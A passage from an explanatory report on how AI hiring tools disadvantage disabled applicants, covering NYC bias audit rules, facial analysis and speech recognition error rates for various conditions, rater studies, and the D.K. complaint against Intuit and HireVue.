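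Rastogi and Joachims propose changing the ranking instead. Their method builds the list from the top down so that reviewers see roughly the same expected share of each group's qualified people. In a small example with four places, it selected 3.0 qualified people on average, against 3.3 for the usual ranking, a modest loss. Human review of candidates the model is uncertain about would also produce labels for training a better model. But the method requires the employer to know each applicant's group, and employers often don't know which applicants are disabled.

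### Why bias audits seldom detect the harm

A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines and refers to race, sex and ethnic groups. It is a rule of thumb, and an employer with a lower ratio can still defend its method by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business. But the rule has shaped how vendors talk about fairness. Of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed in 2019, three, including HireVue, mentioned it on their websites.

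In the worked example, the unfamiliar group's ratio is 0.5% ÷ 10%, or about 0.05. An audit that could identify this group and count enough of its members would easily find the problem.

The first difficulty is identifying which applicants are disabled. One commenter on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* pointed out that disability is hard to estimate from limited data and that people may not feel comfortable disclosing it. US law also restricts what employers may ask about it. Applicants who don't disclose a disability are counted in the comparison group or as unknown. Those who do may be unrepresentative, for example because they needed an accommodation and got one.

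The numbers are then often too small. Suppose 20 applicants disclose a disability and the tool is fair, so each has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that none of them passes is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. An auditor who sees no passes among 20 people therefore can't conclude much, although the same result would occur 90% of the time if the true pass rate were 0.5%.

The four-fifths rule is also unreliable with only 20 disabled applicants. If 10% of other applicants pass, the rule requires at least two of the 20 to pass. A fair tool would fail to meet that requirement 39% of the time, while a tool that halved disabled applicants' chances would meet it 26% of the time.

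With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), an auditor would need about 240 disabled applicants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 10% to 5%. Detecting a fall to 8%, the limit under the four-fifths rule, would take about 1,700. A large employer or a vendor that pools its customers' data might have enough disabled applicants in total, but probably not enough with each condition.

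Pooling all disabilities can also hide the exclusion of a smaller group. Suppose 180 of 200 disabled applicants have conditions such as diabetes that don't affect a recorded interview. They pass at the normal rate of 10%, so 18 get through. The other 20 have conditions that affect their face or speech, and they pass at a rate of 0.5%, so probably none of them does. The overall pass rate is still about 9% and the impact ratio about 0.9, well above the 0.8 limit. Up to a fifth of the disabled applicants could be almost entirely shut out before the ratio fell below that limit.

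The EEOC also said in its 2022 guidance that a tool can be valid for most people and still be inaccurate for someone with a particular disability. It explained that when vendors call a tool "bias-free", they typically mean that they have compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool if necessary. Doing this for disability would not rule out harm to an individual, because "each disability is unique" and one person may do badly however well other disabled people do.

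### What New York City's audits cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited every year and to publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires audits to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but does not require them to cover disability or age.

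Auditors may add other groups but rarely do. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and nearly all covered only the required categories. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which filed the complaint against Intuit and HireVue, but the team has published its data and code. They cite earlier research suggesting that industry lobbying helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the law.

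Adding disability to the list would not by itself solve the problem. For tools that produce a score, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. In the worked example, half of both the familiar and unfamiliar applicants score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity, but at the employer's real cut-off it is 0.05. The measure would be better at detecting a drop in a group's average score. If a small group scored 0.3 points lower on average but had the normal spread, about 27% of its members would score above the median, for a ratio of 0.55.

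Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised the median measure for this reason in *Local Law 144*, before the rule became final. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits. In their first example, two groups have the same average score but different spreads. The median measure shows perfect fairness however much the spreads differ, although a high cut-off excludes more of the group with the narrower spread. The researchers also examined ten models that a recruitment company had used to score more than 77,000 applicants. In three of the 20 comparisons by gender or ethnicity, the ratio for at least one group was below 0.8 at the company's actual cut-off, but no group's ratio was below 0.8 at the median. They recommend measures that account for every possible cut-off.

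An auditor may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. Many individual disabilities would fall below that limit. The department's example of an audit shows why the exception exists. One of its categories contains four men, so a single person changes that category's scoring rate by 25 percentage points.

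Missing data weaken even the required comparisons. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule excludes them from the calculations, and guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), forbids auditors to fill the gaps with inferred data. Applicants would probably be even less willing to disclose a disability than their sex or race.

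Local Law 144 does not require an employer to change or abandon a tool after a bad audit result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks. The law firm expects stricter enforcement as a result. That would probably produce more audits by sex and race, but employers would still not have to publish figures on disability.

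## Faces, eye contact and movement

To score a face, software first finds it in each frame of the video and places points called landmarks along the eyebrows, eyelids, lips and other features. It then estimates which facial muscles are moving and how strongly. Many programs report these movements as numbered "action units" from a catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* lists the muscles that produce each one, such as the three that pull the eyebrows down in unit 4.

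Some products also label facial expressions as emotions. According to *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, a review of methods for measuring emotion, such software recognises happiness best. It is less accurate for anger, fear and sadness, especially when people are not posing.

Eye contact features usually combine the direction of the eyes with the angle of the head. In a recorded video interview there is nobody to make eye contact with, so the software can only estimate how much of the time the applicant looks at or near the camera. Movement features track the position of the head, shoulders and hands to measure posture, gesture and fidgeting.

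### How disability changes the measurements

Autistic adults differ from other adults in facial expression, eye contact and movement, but not all in the same direction. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which some autistic people avoid eye contact and others hold it intensely. Many gesture less, though one study found that autistic adults used interactive gestures more often. Their expressions may be flatter or may not match what they are saying. Estimates of how many autistic people make repetitive movements, such as hand flapping, range from 22% to 98%. A vendor therefore couldn't correct for autism by adding a fixed number of points to each autistic applicant's score.

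Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, often on one side, so a smile may lift only one corner of the mouth. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* reports that between 20% and 30% of patients do not recover and are left with involuntary movements that accompany intended ones, such as an eye that can close during a smile. Other people often see negative emotion in these patients' faces even when the patients are smiling, and judge them less likeable and less trustworthy.

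Parkinson's disease can reduce spontaneous facial movement and blinking, so an interested person may look bored. It can also cause a tremor. People with tic disorders, dystonia or some forms of cerebral palsy make involuntary movements, which software may count as fidgeting or poor posture.

A blind applicant may not know exactly where the camera is, and some eye conditions make the eyes drift or flicker. In IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026), the disability adviser Susan Scott-Parker gives the example of a recruiter telling a graduate with sight loss to look straight into a camera she cannot see.

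### Tests of facial analysis software

The clearest measurements concern facial palsy. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues, 2019) tested a popular program that places 68 landmarks on a face and was trained on 11,500 photographs of healthy people. Guarin's team compared the program's landmarks with those placed by clinicians on 80 photographs of ten patients and 80 of ten healthy people. As a share of the distance between the eyes, the average error was 8.6% for patients and 7.1% for the healthy group. The difference is only about a millimetre on an adult face, but the obvious mistakes were around the lips and the outline of the face, and software needs to locate the lips to measure a smile.

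The researchers then retrained the program on 1,440 photographs of 180 other patients. The error for patients fell to 6.0%, with no significant change for healthy people. So a fairly small set of suitable photographs removed the disadvantage, at least for front-facing pictures taken in good light. The team put the retrained model into a clinical program called Emotrics. In a later study, *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, clinicians using Emotrics still had to correct some landmarks by hand.

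Errors are much larger when software has to name an emotion. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues with images of 45 patients showing six basic emotions. The software identified 24% of the emotions correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Training on images of people with facial palsy raised accuracy to 67%, ranging from 72% for mild paralysis to 62% for severe.

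Retraining of this kind corrects the measurement but not the weight that a hiring model gives to smiling.

The nearest test for autism involved children. *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* tested emotion software from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Sighthound on video frames of autistic children. Together the four products correctly identified 64% of 1,209 frames that showed an emotion and 56% of 1,393 neutral frames. Most recognised happiness consistently, but none identified more than a third of the sad, disgusted or angry frames. These figures cover only autistic children, and such software is generally worse at recognising negative emotions, so it is unclear how much of the error was related to autism.

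*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's and ClarifAI's software on 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. Amazon's software identified gender correctly in 93% of the first group and 97% of the second, and ClarifAI's in 91% and 98%. Both identified gender correctly for only 85% of males with Down syndrome. They were about equally accurate on age in the two groups, but mislabelled adults as children more often in the Down syndrome group. The photographs came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. Interview software has no legitimate reason to score gender or age, so this test mainly shows that general facial analysis can be less accurate for a disabled group.

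None of these researchers tested a hiring product, and there appear to be no published error rates for interview-scoring software on people with any of these conditions. For Parkinson's disease, blindness and tic disorders, the claim that such software makes mistakes is still inferred from how it works. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) explicitly presents the likely misreading of faces affected by autism, stroke or Parkinson's disease as a hypothesis.

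### The same interviews on video and on paper

The evidence on how presentation affects human raters is better. If people rate the same answers from a video and from a transcript, the difference between the ratings shows the effect of how the candidate looks and sounds.

*Seeing is Disliking* (Whelpley and May, 2022) used mock interviews with 30 US college students, half of them autistic. According to *How Long Does it Last* (May, Whelpley and colleagues, 2025), which reused the videos, each student had five minutes to prepare a five-minute speech on why they were qualified for their dream job. The recordings lasted about four and a half minutes on average.

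Other students, who did not know that some of the candidates were autistic, then rated them on nine qualities, including likeability, confidence, awkwardness and qualifications, and said whether they would hire them. The University of Vermont's *Seeing is Disliking* (2023), a plain-language summary of the experiment, reports 151 raters for the videos and 158 for the transcripts.

Raters who watched the videos considered the autistic candidates as qualified as the non-autistic candidates but less likeable, less trustworthy and far more awkward, and were less willing to hire them. Raters who read the transcripts were more willing to hire the autistic candidates than the non-autistic candidates and considered them more qualified. They also rated the autistic candidates as more attractive without having seen them, which suggests that a good general impression raised all the ratings.

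The raters were students, not recruiters, and the candidates gave a speech instead of answering an interviewer's questions. But a recorded video interview is also a speech to a camera, so the experiment is closer to that than to a conversation. The autistic candidates had five minutes to prepare, the longest fixed preparation time HireVue offers employers, and still did worse on video.

The two groups may have differed in other ways besides autism. *Seeing past different signals in the job interview* (Comer, Lenaghan and Motro, 2023) partly avoided this problem by using a mock candidate who presented as either autistic or neurotypical. The candidate made a worse first impression and was rated less suitable for the job when presenting as autistic.

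Norris, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews*, used full mock interviews with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults in Britain. In their first study, 90 people with little interviewing experience each watched one video and rated the candidate's behaviour on seven-point scales. They rated the autistic candidates' eye contact as less natural (3.67 against 4.65), and their gestures too (3.85 against 4.86). These are large gaps, of about 0.75 and 0.9 standard deviations. Ratings of how natural the candidates' facial expressions and body language seemed did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the researchers compared 20 ratings, and the result for eye contact was only just significant (p = .042), so it could be due to chance.

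In the second study, 90 other people, most with some interviewing experience, each rated one candidate from a video and another from a transcript. They rated nine qualities on a scale from 0 to 4. Video raised the ratings of non-autistic candidates for confidence and communication, but made little difference for autistic candidates:

| Quality | Candidates | Transcript | Video | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
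| Confidence | Non-autistic | 1.64 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| Confidence | Autistic | 1.29 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| Good communicator | Non-autistic | 1.57 | 2.36 | 1.06 |
| Good communicator | Autistic | 1.17 | 1.40 | 0.34 |

The effect size here is the average change from transcript to video divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The gap between the groups on communication grew from 0.40 points in transcripts to 0.96 on video. The groups' gains differed significantly for these two qualities (p = .033 and .031) but not for the other seven. A joint test across all nine was also significant (p = .008), which makes chance a less likely explanation.

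Unlike Whelpley and May, Norris and colleagues did not find that the order of the two groups reversed in the transcripts. The autistic candidates' average ratings were still lower on all nine qualities, although the overall difference between the groups was not significant. An earlier study from the same project, *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, also found that employers who read transcripts rated autistic candidates lower on confidence, communication and likeability.

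Differences in the questions may explain the different results. Whelpley and May told candidates exactly what to talk about and gave them time to prepare. In the British interviews, candidates answered standard questions such as "Tell me a little bit about yourself", which don't make clear what the interviewer wants to know. Adapting the questions improved employers' impressions of both groups. Removing the video therefore eliminates one disadvantage for autistic candidates, but doesn't make vague questions easier to answer.

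### From human raters to software

These results apply most directly to models that are trained on human ratings of videos and use eye contact or gestures as inputs. Such a model could penalise autistic applicants even if its training data include none, because raters may also mark down other people who look away from the camera.

The results also matter if a vendor itself chooses to give credit for eye contact or lively gestures. Suppose eye contact has a weight of 0.2 and autistic applicants score 0.75 standard deviations lower on it, as they did in the human ratings. They would lose 0.15 points on average. With the spread of scores and cut-off from the earlier example, about 6% of them would pass, compared with 10% of equally able applicants without this loss.

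Software might not respond to the same things as human raters. Logos and colleagues describe a study in which researchers coded the eye contact, repetitive movements and emotional expression of 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic witnesses on video. They found no significant differences between the groups in these behaviours, yet observers judged the autistic witnesses less credible. The observers were apparently responding to something the researchers had not coded. A model that uses a short list of features might also miss it and so penalise autistic applicants less than people do. A neural network trained on the whole video would be more likely to learn it.

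Whelpley and May's results are mostly encouraging for a model that uses only transcripts. Even if applicants' faces and voices influenced the raters who produced its labels, the model can reproduce that influence only through the words, and autistic candidates' words scored well when the question was clear. The model might therefore score autistic candidates higher than the raters did.

People can also change how they judge a candidate when they learn more. *Changing Outcomes for Job Candidates with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (May, Whelpley and Kaup, 2025) found that the hiring gap on video closed when raters had training about autism and knew which candidates were autistic. A fixed scoring formula does not adjust in this way unless someone changes it.

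### The Bavarian broadcaster's test

Journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested commercial software from Retorio, a Munich company, that produced a Big Five personality profile from a short video. *AI Automation Lab Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a document about the broadcaster's data journalism teams, dates the investigation to 2021.

The journalists recorded an actress several times with changes to her appearance. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reported that the software rated her less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. According to IHRB, she lost 10 points with the glasses and gained 20 with the headscarf.

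The journalists also altered recordings of other people. When they darkened a video of a Black woman, the software rated her as less agreeable and more neurotic. When they added a bookshelf or a picture behind an Asian man, it rated him as much more conscientious. Changes to the sound had little effect.

Retorio replied that a normal job interview takes such factors into account too. If so, the software reproduces recruiters' first impressions. A bookshelf is not evidence of conscientiousness, and most people who wear glasses need them to see well.

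The test involved only a few people and one product, which may have changed since. It also measured personality profiles, not hiring decisions, and none of the reported changes involved a visible disability. Scott-Parker asks how the software would have responded to a hearing aid, a wheelchair or arthritic hands, and says no one knows.

Vendors could check how a visible detail affects scores by changing only that detail and comparing the results. *Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) presents a method for auditing personality scores from video interviews by comparing applicants with altered versions of themselves. It mentions gender, ethnicity and age as attributes. Applying the method to disability would be harder, because a realistic altered video would have to show how a condition affects movement over time as well as appearance.

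### When expressiveness is part of the job

Employers may object that they are hiring for an expressive face and a confident manner. This is reasonable in some jobs. An actor has to control their face, and a sign language interpreter uses facial movements as part of the grammar. An assessment for these jobs that ignored expression would miss an essential skill.

In many other jobs, expressiveness may only have correlated with past success. Call centre customers, for example, can't see the agent's face. If agents who smiled more in their interviews later got better customer ratings, it may be because they felt at ease or had done similar work before. An agent with facial palsy could be just as relaxed and experienced without smiling. The model would be using smiling as a proxy for qualities it could measure in other ways, such as scoring what the applicant says about dealing with customers.

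Jobs that involve meeting customers in person are harder to classify. A hotel receptionist has to make guests feel welcome, usually by smiling, but a receptionist with little facial movement can also do it through words, tone of voice and attention to what guests need. It therefore matters whether the employer defines the requirement as smiling or as making guests feel welcome. The broader definition still lets the employer reject someone who is rude.

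Customers may also share the prejudices of the raters in these experiments. If customers trust a salesperson with facial palsy less, that person may sell less, and facial movement will then correlate with performance. A high validity figure would not settle whether the employer should score facial movement, because the figure would partly reflect how customers treat disabled people.

Even when expression matters for a job, a recorded interview is a poor way to measure it. The applicant talks to a camera that gives no response, whereas a receptionist or salesperson can react to the other person. *Autism and the Case Against Job Interviews* lists eye contact, understanding facial expressions and judging how much to say among the things autistic people tend to find difficult in interviews. A data analyst may need to do little of this at work.

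An employer that wants to score facial movement should be able to explain which task requires it and show that it predicts performance in that task. This may be difficult, as HireVue's experience suggests. The company said it dropped visual analysis because it added little to the analysis of applicants' words. If a job depends on how an audience responds, the employer could ask applicants to give a short presentation to real people and rate how well they get the message across. That would give credit to an applicant who holds the audience's attention without much facial movement.

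## Speech that the software mishears

Products that score only the transcript depend on automatic speech recognition to turn the applicant's speech into text. When this software makes mistakes, the product scores an answer that the applicant did not give. The leading systems make few mistakes with most speakers, but they get at least half the words wrong with some deaf speakers and some people with speech disabilities.

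### From a wrong word to a low score

The scoring models described earlier give credit for particular words, so an applicant who says "apologised" loses that credit if the transcript reads "a polished". In HireVue's models, one wrong word can also change the values that the language model RoBERTa gives to the words around it. Missing words shorten the transcript, and some models give short answers lower scores. A garbled transcript may also resemble a poor communicator's answers, and in HireVue's models this resemblance can affect the score for every competency.

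Suppose a good answer contains ten words that each add 0.05 points to the score. The applicant loses 0.025 points on average if the software gets 5% of those words wrong, and 0.25 points if it gets 50% wrong. In the earlier examples, 10% of applicants pass. With the same spread of scores and cut-off, only about 4% of an equally able group would pass if every member lost the extra 0.225 points. Strong answers lose the most because they contain more of these words. An error can also raise a score by removing a word that the model marks down, but a good answer has few of those.

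The recruiter then sees a low score or a bottom tier and cannot tell from it whether the answer or the transcript was bad. Anyone who played the recording could probably tell, but few recruiters may do so.

A large language model that scores the transcript may be less affected by misheard words, since it can sometimes infer the intended word from the rest of the answer, but it can't recover a missing sentence.

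### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

The rate can exceed 100%, because the software can add any number of words. Suppose an applicant describes dealing with an angry customer, and two systems transcribe the answer:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| What the applicant said | I did not argue with the customer. I listened, apologised and offered a refund. |
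| First transcript | I did not argue with a customer. I listened and apologised and offered refund. |
| Second transcript | I did argue with the customer. I listened, apologised and offered her a reason. |

Each transcript has one wrong word, one missing word and one added word. The applicant spoke 14 words, so both have a word error rate of 3 ÷ 14, or 21%. The first still describes someone who stayed calm and solved the problem, but the second describes someone who argued with the customer and offered an excuse instead of a refund.

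Real systems make errors of this kind. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to build speech recognition for people with speech disabilities. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", and another as "how to spell exercise". The first has the lower word error rate, 20% against 40%, but loses the meaning. Across the leading entries, systems with lower word error rates nearly always preserved meaning better. Word error rate is therefore a good way to compare systems, but a less reliable guide to whether a particular answer kept its meaning.

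Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, point out that word error rate doesn't distinguish between scattered mistakes and a single large gap. If the software drops one sentence out of eleven and gets the rest right, the error rate is about 9%, the same as if it had misheard one word in eleven throughout. In an interview answer, the missing sentence might be the one that explains how the applicant solved the problem.

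### Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers

For comparison, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the error rate of the best current system at around 2% for people reading aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech. Interview answers are mostly spontaneous, so the 5% to 12% range is the fairer benchmark.

The best-known figures for deaf speakers come from Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*. They ran recordings of 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people through systems from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average error rate was 52.6% for the first group and 5.0% for the second. But the rate varied enormously among deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers:

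| Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligible speech | 9.5% |
| Moderately intelligible speech | 46.6% |
| Speech of low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| Lost hearing after learning to speak | 37.1% |
| Lost hearing before learning to speak | 80.5% |
| Communicate by speech only | 19.7% |
| Communicate by speech and sign language | 51.5% |
| Communicate mainly by sign language | 70.2% |

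An employer therefore can't assume that the software will fail for every deaf applicant, or that it will work for one because it worked for another.

Wu and Jain (2025), in *EvolveCaptions*, found a similar error rate, a median of 49.5%, when 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud. Each person then recorded about four and a half minutes of short phrases containing words the software had got wrong, and the researchers used these recordings to retrain it for that person. The median fell to 34.5%, and the rate fell for all 12 people. The study used a small, free version of OpenAI's Whisper that could be retrained in under a minute, so larger systems would probably have started with a lower error rate.

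Several participants said they already slowed down, rehearsed or pronounced words with exaggerated care when they used captioning software. One said the software could not recognise a couple of words "no matter how hard I tried".

No published study appears to have tested the newest commercial systems on deaf speakers, so it is unclear how much the figures in the table have improved.

### People who stammer

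Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 freely available models on recorded interviews with people who stammer. The best model had an error rate of 13.9%, the large version of Whisper had 16.1%, and the worst had 73%. The best two rates are not far above the range for ordinary spontaneous speech, so stammering is probably a smaller problem for a good current system than a strong deaf accent is. The errors can still matter in an interview, as when the best model transcribed "for uh as long as I was in the workforce" as "for long-standing the workforce".

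These rates compare the transcript with what the speaker meant to say, leaving out repeated words and sounds. Software can also try to transcribe everything the speaker said. Someone who means "I want to go" might say "I I want to uhmm go", and either version can be correct, depending on the purpose. The model that was best at transcribing everything said had an error rate of 17.2% on that task, but 27.4% when Toyin and colleagues compared its output with the intended words.

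A vendor's choice between a transcript that keeps repetitions and one that gives only the intended words can affect the score. The first is faithful to the recording, but a scoring model may rate the answer as rambling or hesitant. The second avoids this problem if the software identifies the intended words correctly. The speech models performed worst on repeated parts of words and repeated groups of words, and best on drawn-out sounds, which slow a word down but leave it recognisable.

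The number of interruptions and repetitions in a person's speech is a poor predictor of how accurately the software will transcribe it. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026), the speaker with the most interruptions and repetitions had about an average number of transcription errors, while the speaker with the second most had more errors than anyone else.

Long pauses cause a different error. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes how Whisper invents sentences when nobody is speaking. This happens more often with speakers who pause for longer, as people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, tend to do. In an interview, the scoring model would treat an invented sentence as part of the applicant's answer.

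### Dysarthria and quiet speech

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or poorly coordinated speech caused by a neurological condition such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with dysarthria:

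| Severity | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (2 speakers) | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate (2 speakers) | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe (4 speakers) | 51.8% | 68.8% |

For mild dysarthria, most systems were as accurate as they are with typical speakers. For moderate dysarthria, the leading systems still preserved much of the meaning, so a scoring model might recover the gist of an answer. Much of the meaning was lost for severe dysarthria, and large language models that process sound directly did no better there than conventional systems. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages. Instructing it to transcribe the English word for word lowered its error rate from 60% to 53%.

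Eight speakers are too few for precise estimates, and even among those with severe dysarthria, individual average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%. The speakers also wore headset microphones, which probably made their speech easier to recognise than a laptop microphone would. Newer systems may do better.

Better training data can greatly reduce these errors. The competition described by Zheng and colleagues gave teams about 290 hours of recordings from 369 people with conditions that affect speech, mostly Parkinson's disease. On people whose recordings were not in the training data, the winning system had an error rate of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for a standard version of Whisper. So a vendor could more than halve the errors for many of these applicants without asking each of them for recordings. Spontaneous answers remain harder to transcribe. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent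 Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that a version of Whisper trained on similar recordings had an overall error rate of 10.7% but did worst on spontaneous speech.

Parkinson's disease can also make a voice breathy or reduce it to a whisper. Mansoor and colleagues tested whispering with one speaker, a member of their team. In normal speech, Zoom's system had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to 8.8%. Zoom's system left out more than a quarter of the whispered words.

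The software around the recogniser can also cause errors. To save time, many products first run a small program that detects speech and discards everything else. When the researchers put one in front of Whisper, the error rate for whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the program discarded speech that it classified as silence. A deliberate whisper only roughly approximates the voice of someone with Parkinson's disease, but the result shows that a vendor has to test its whole product with quiet speakers, even if its recogniser does well in published tests.

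None of these studies tested a hiring product or measured how transcription errors changed interview scores.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against HireVue and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and uses American Sign Language. She describes herself as Deaf, with a capital D, because she identifies with Deaf culture. The following account comes from her and her lawyers.

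D.K. began working for Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' tax questions during the tax season. Customers rated her highly and she received a bonus every year. But the software Intuit used to measure how closely employees followed their scripts on calls gave her an unexpectedly low score. She and her manager realised that the software was not recognising all her words. Intuit told her that it could not make the measure more accurate, and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

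If this account is right, it is the best evidence in the complaint that speech recognition has trouble with D.K.'s voice. The script showed what she was supposed to say, so her manager could see that the software was wrong. An interview answer has no script, so a similar error would be much harder to notice.

In 2021 Intuit promoted her to a position supporting about 400 tax associates, mostly by text message and sometimes by video call. She again earned a bonus every year. In 2023 she joined the company's accessibility team and warned its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but she heard nothing more.

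In spring 2024, encouraged by a manager on the hiring team, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager. On 21 June Intuit invited her to a HireVue video interview. The email explained that the questions were timed, but it did not mention accommodations and gave only an address for technical support. She knew from her work whom to ask, and requested a professional captioner to type the spoken instructions and questions as she listened. She did not ask for a sign language interpreter, because the interpreters Intuit had provided before could not interpret complex tax terms. She was also afraid that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances.

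Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on, but according to the complaint, she found no such option when she started. D.K. (2025), in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*, says only that the subtitles "weren't there for all the content", so some of it may have had them. She used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions, mostly about managing people. She felt confident about her answers.

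Intuit rejected D.K. on 13 August in an automated email. In September she received advice to give "more concise and direct answers", project confidence and "practice active listening". She believed that HireVue's software had written the advice because of the return address and the generic wording.

### What the companies dispute

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint rests on a mistaken assumption about the technology and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit told the publication that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

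HireVue's reply is plausible because the company has said before that most of its customers do not use its AI-based assessments. If the reply is correct, HireVue's scoring model could not have lowered D.K.'s score. The people who reviewed her answers might still have reacted to her accent, but the complaint offers no direct evidence of that. The complaint's claims about scoring are also cautious, describing what HireVue's software can do and what likely happened.

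The advice to be concise and listen actively could have come from software, a standard template or a person who watched the interview. Even if software wrote the advice, it may not have scored her answers. Records of whether anyone turned on AI scoring, and of any transcript or score, would be much stronger evidence. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but according to the complaint, Intuit had shared few documents by the time her lawyers filed it.

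HireVue's denial does not resolve the complaint about captions, because a deaf applicant needs to know what the questions are no matter who or what scores the answers. On captions, the parties dispute what the applicant asked for, what Intuit offered and whether the subtitles worked.

The complaint also alleges discrimination by race. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites research in which commercial speech recognition made more errors with speakers of Indigenous languages than with speakers of dominant varieties of English. Again, this could have affected D.K. only if software processed her answers, and the effect would be hard to separate from that of her deaf accent.

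Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* (2025) that the two agencies first investigate and may then try to arrange a settlement. D.K. can go to court once she has a right-to-sue letter. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling, settlement or lawsuit. Her lawyers' page about the case, Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, mentions only the complaint to the agencies. The ACLU (2026) has since asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation, partly over concerns that its AI video interviews work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

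### Access to the questions and scoring of the answers

D.K.'s complaint describes two problems involving speech recognition. She had trouble finding out what the interviewer was asking, which she read through Chrome's captions, and she believes that software then misunderstood her answers. HireVue's software, if Intuit used it, turned her speech into text for a scoring model.

The captioner she requested would have solved only the first problem. She would have known what she was being asked, but her answers would have gone through the same transcription and scoring. To solve the second, Intuit would have had to change how it transcribed or judged her answers, for example by having a person who could understand her speech watch the recording.

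The first problem is usually easy to solve in a recorded interview. The employer knows the questions in advance, so it can show them as text or check the subtitles before anyone applies.

Both problems can also lower the same applicant's score. An applicant who misreads a question may give a clear answer to a different question, and a perfect transcript of that answer will still get a low score. A recruiter who sees only the score can't tell whether the applicant misunderstood the question, the software transcribed the answer wrongly or the answer itself was weak.

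Many applicants have only one of the two problems. A deaf person whose speech is highly intelligible may need only written questions. Someone with severe dysarthria may hear every question perfectly, so offering them captions would not help.

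## Games and personality questionnaires

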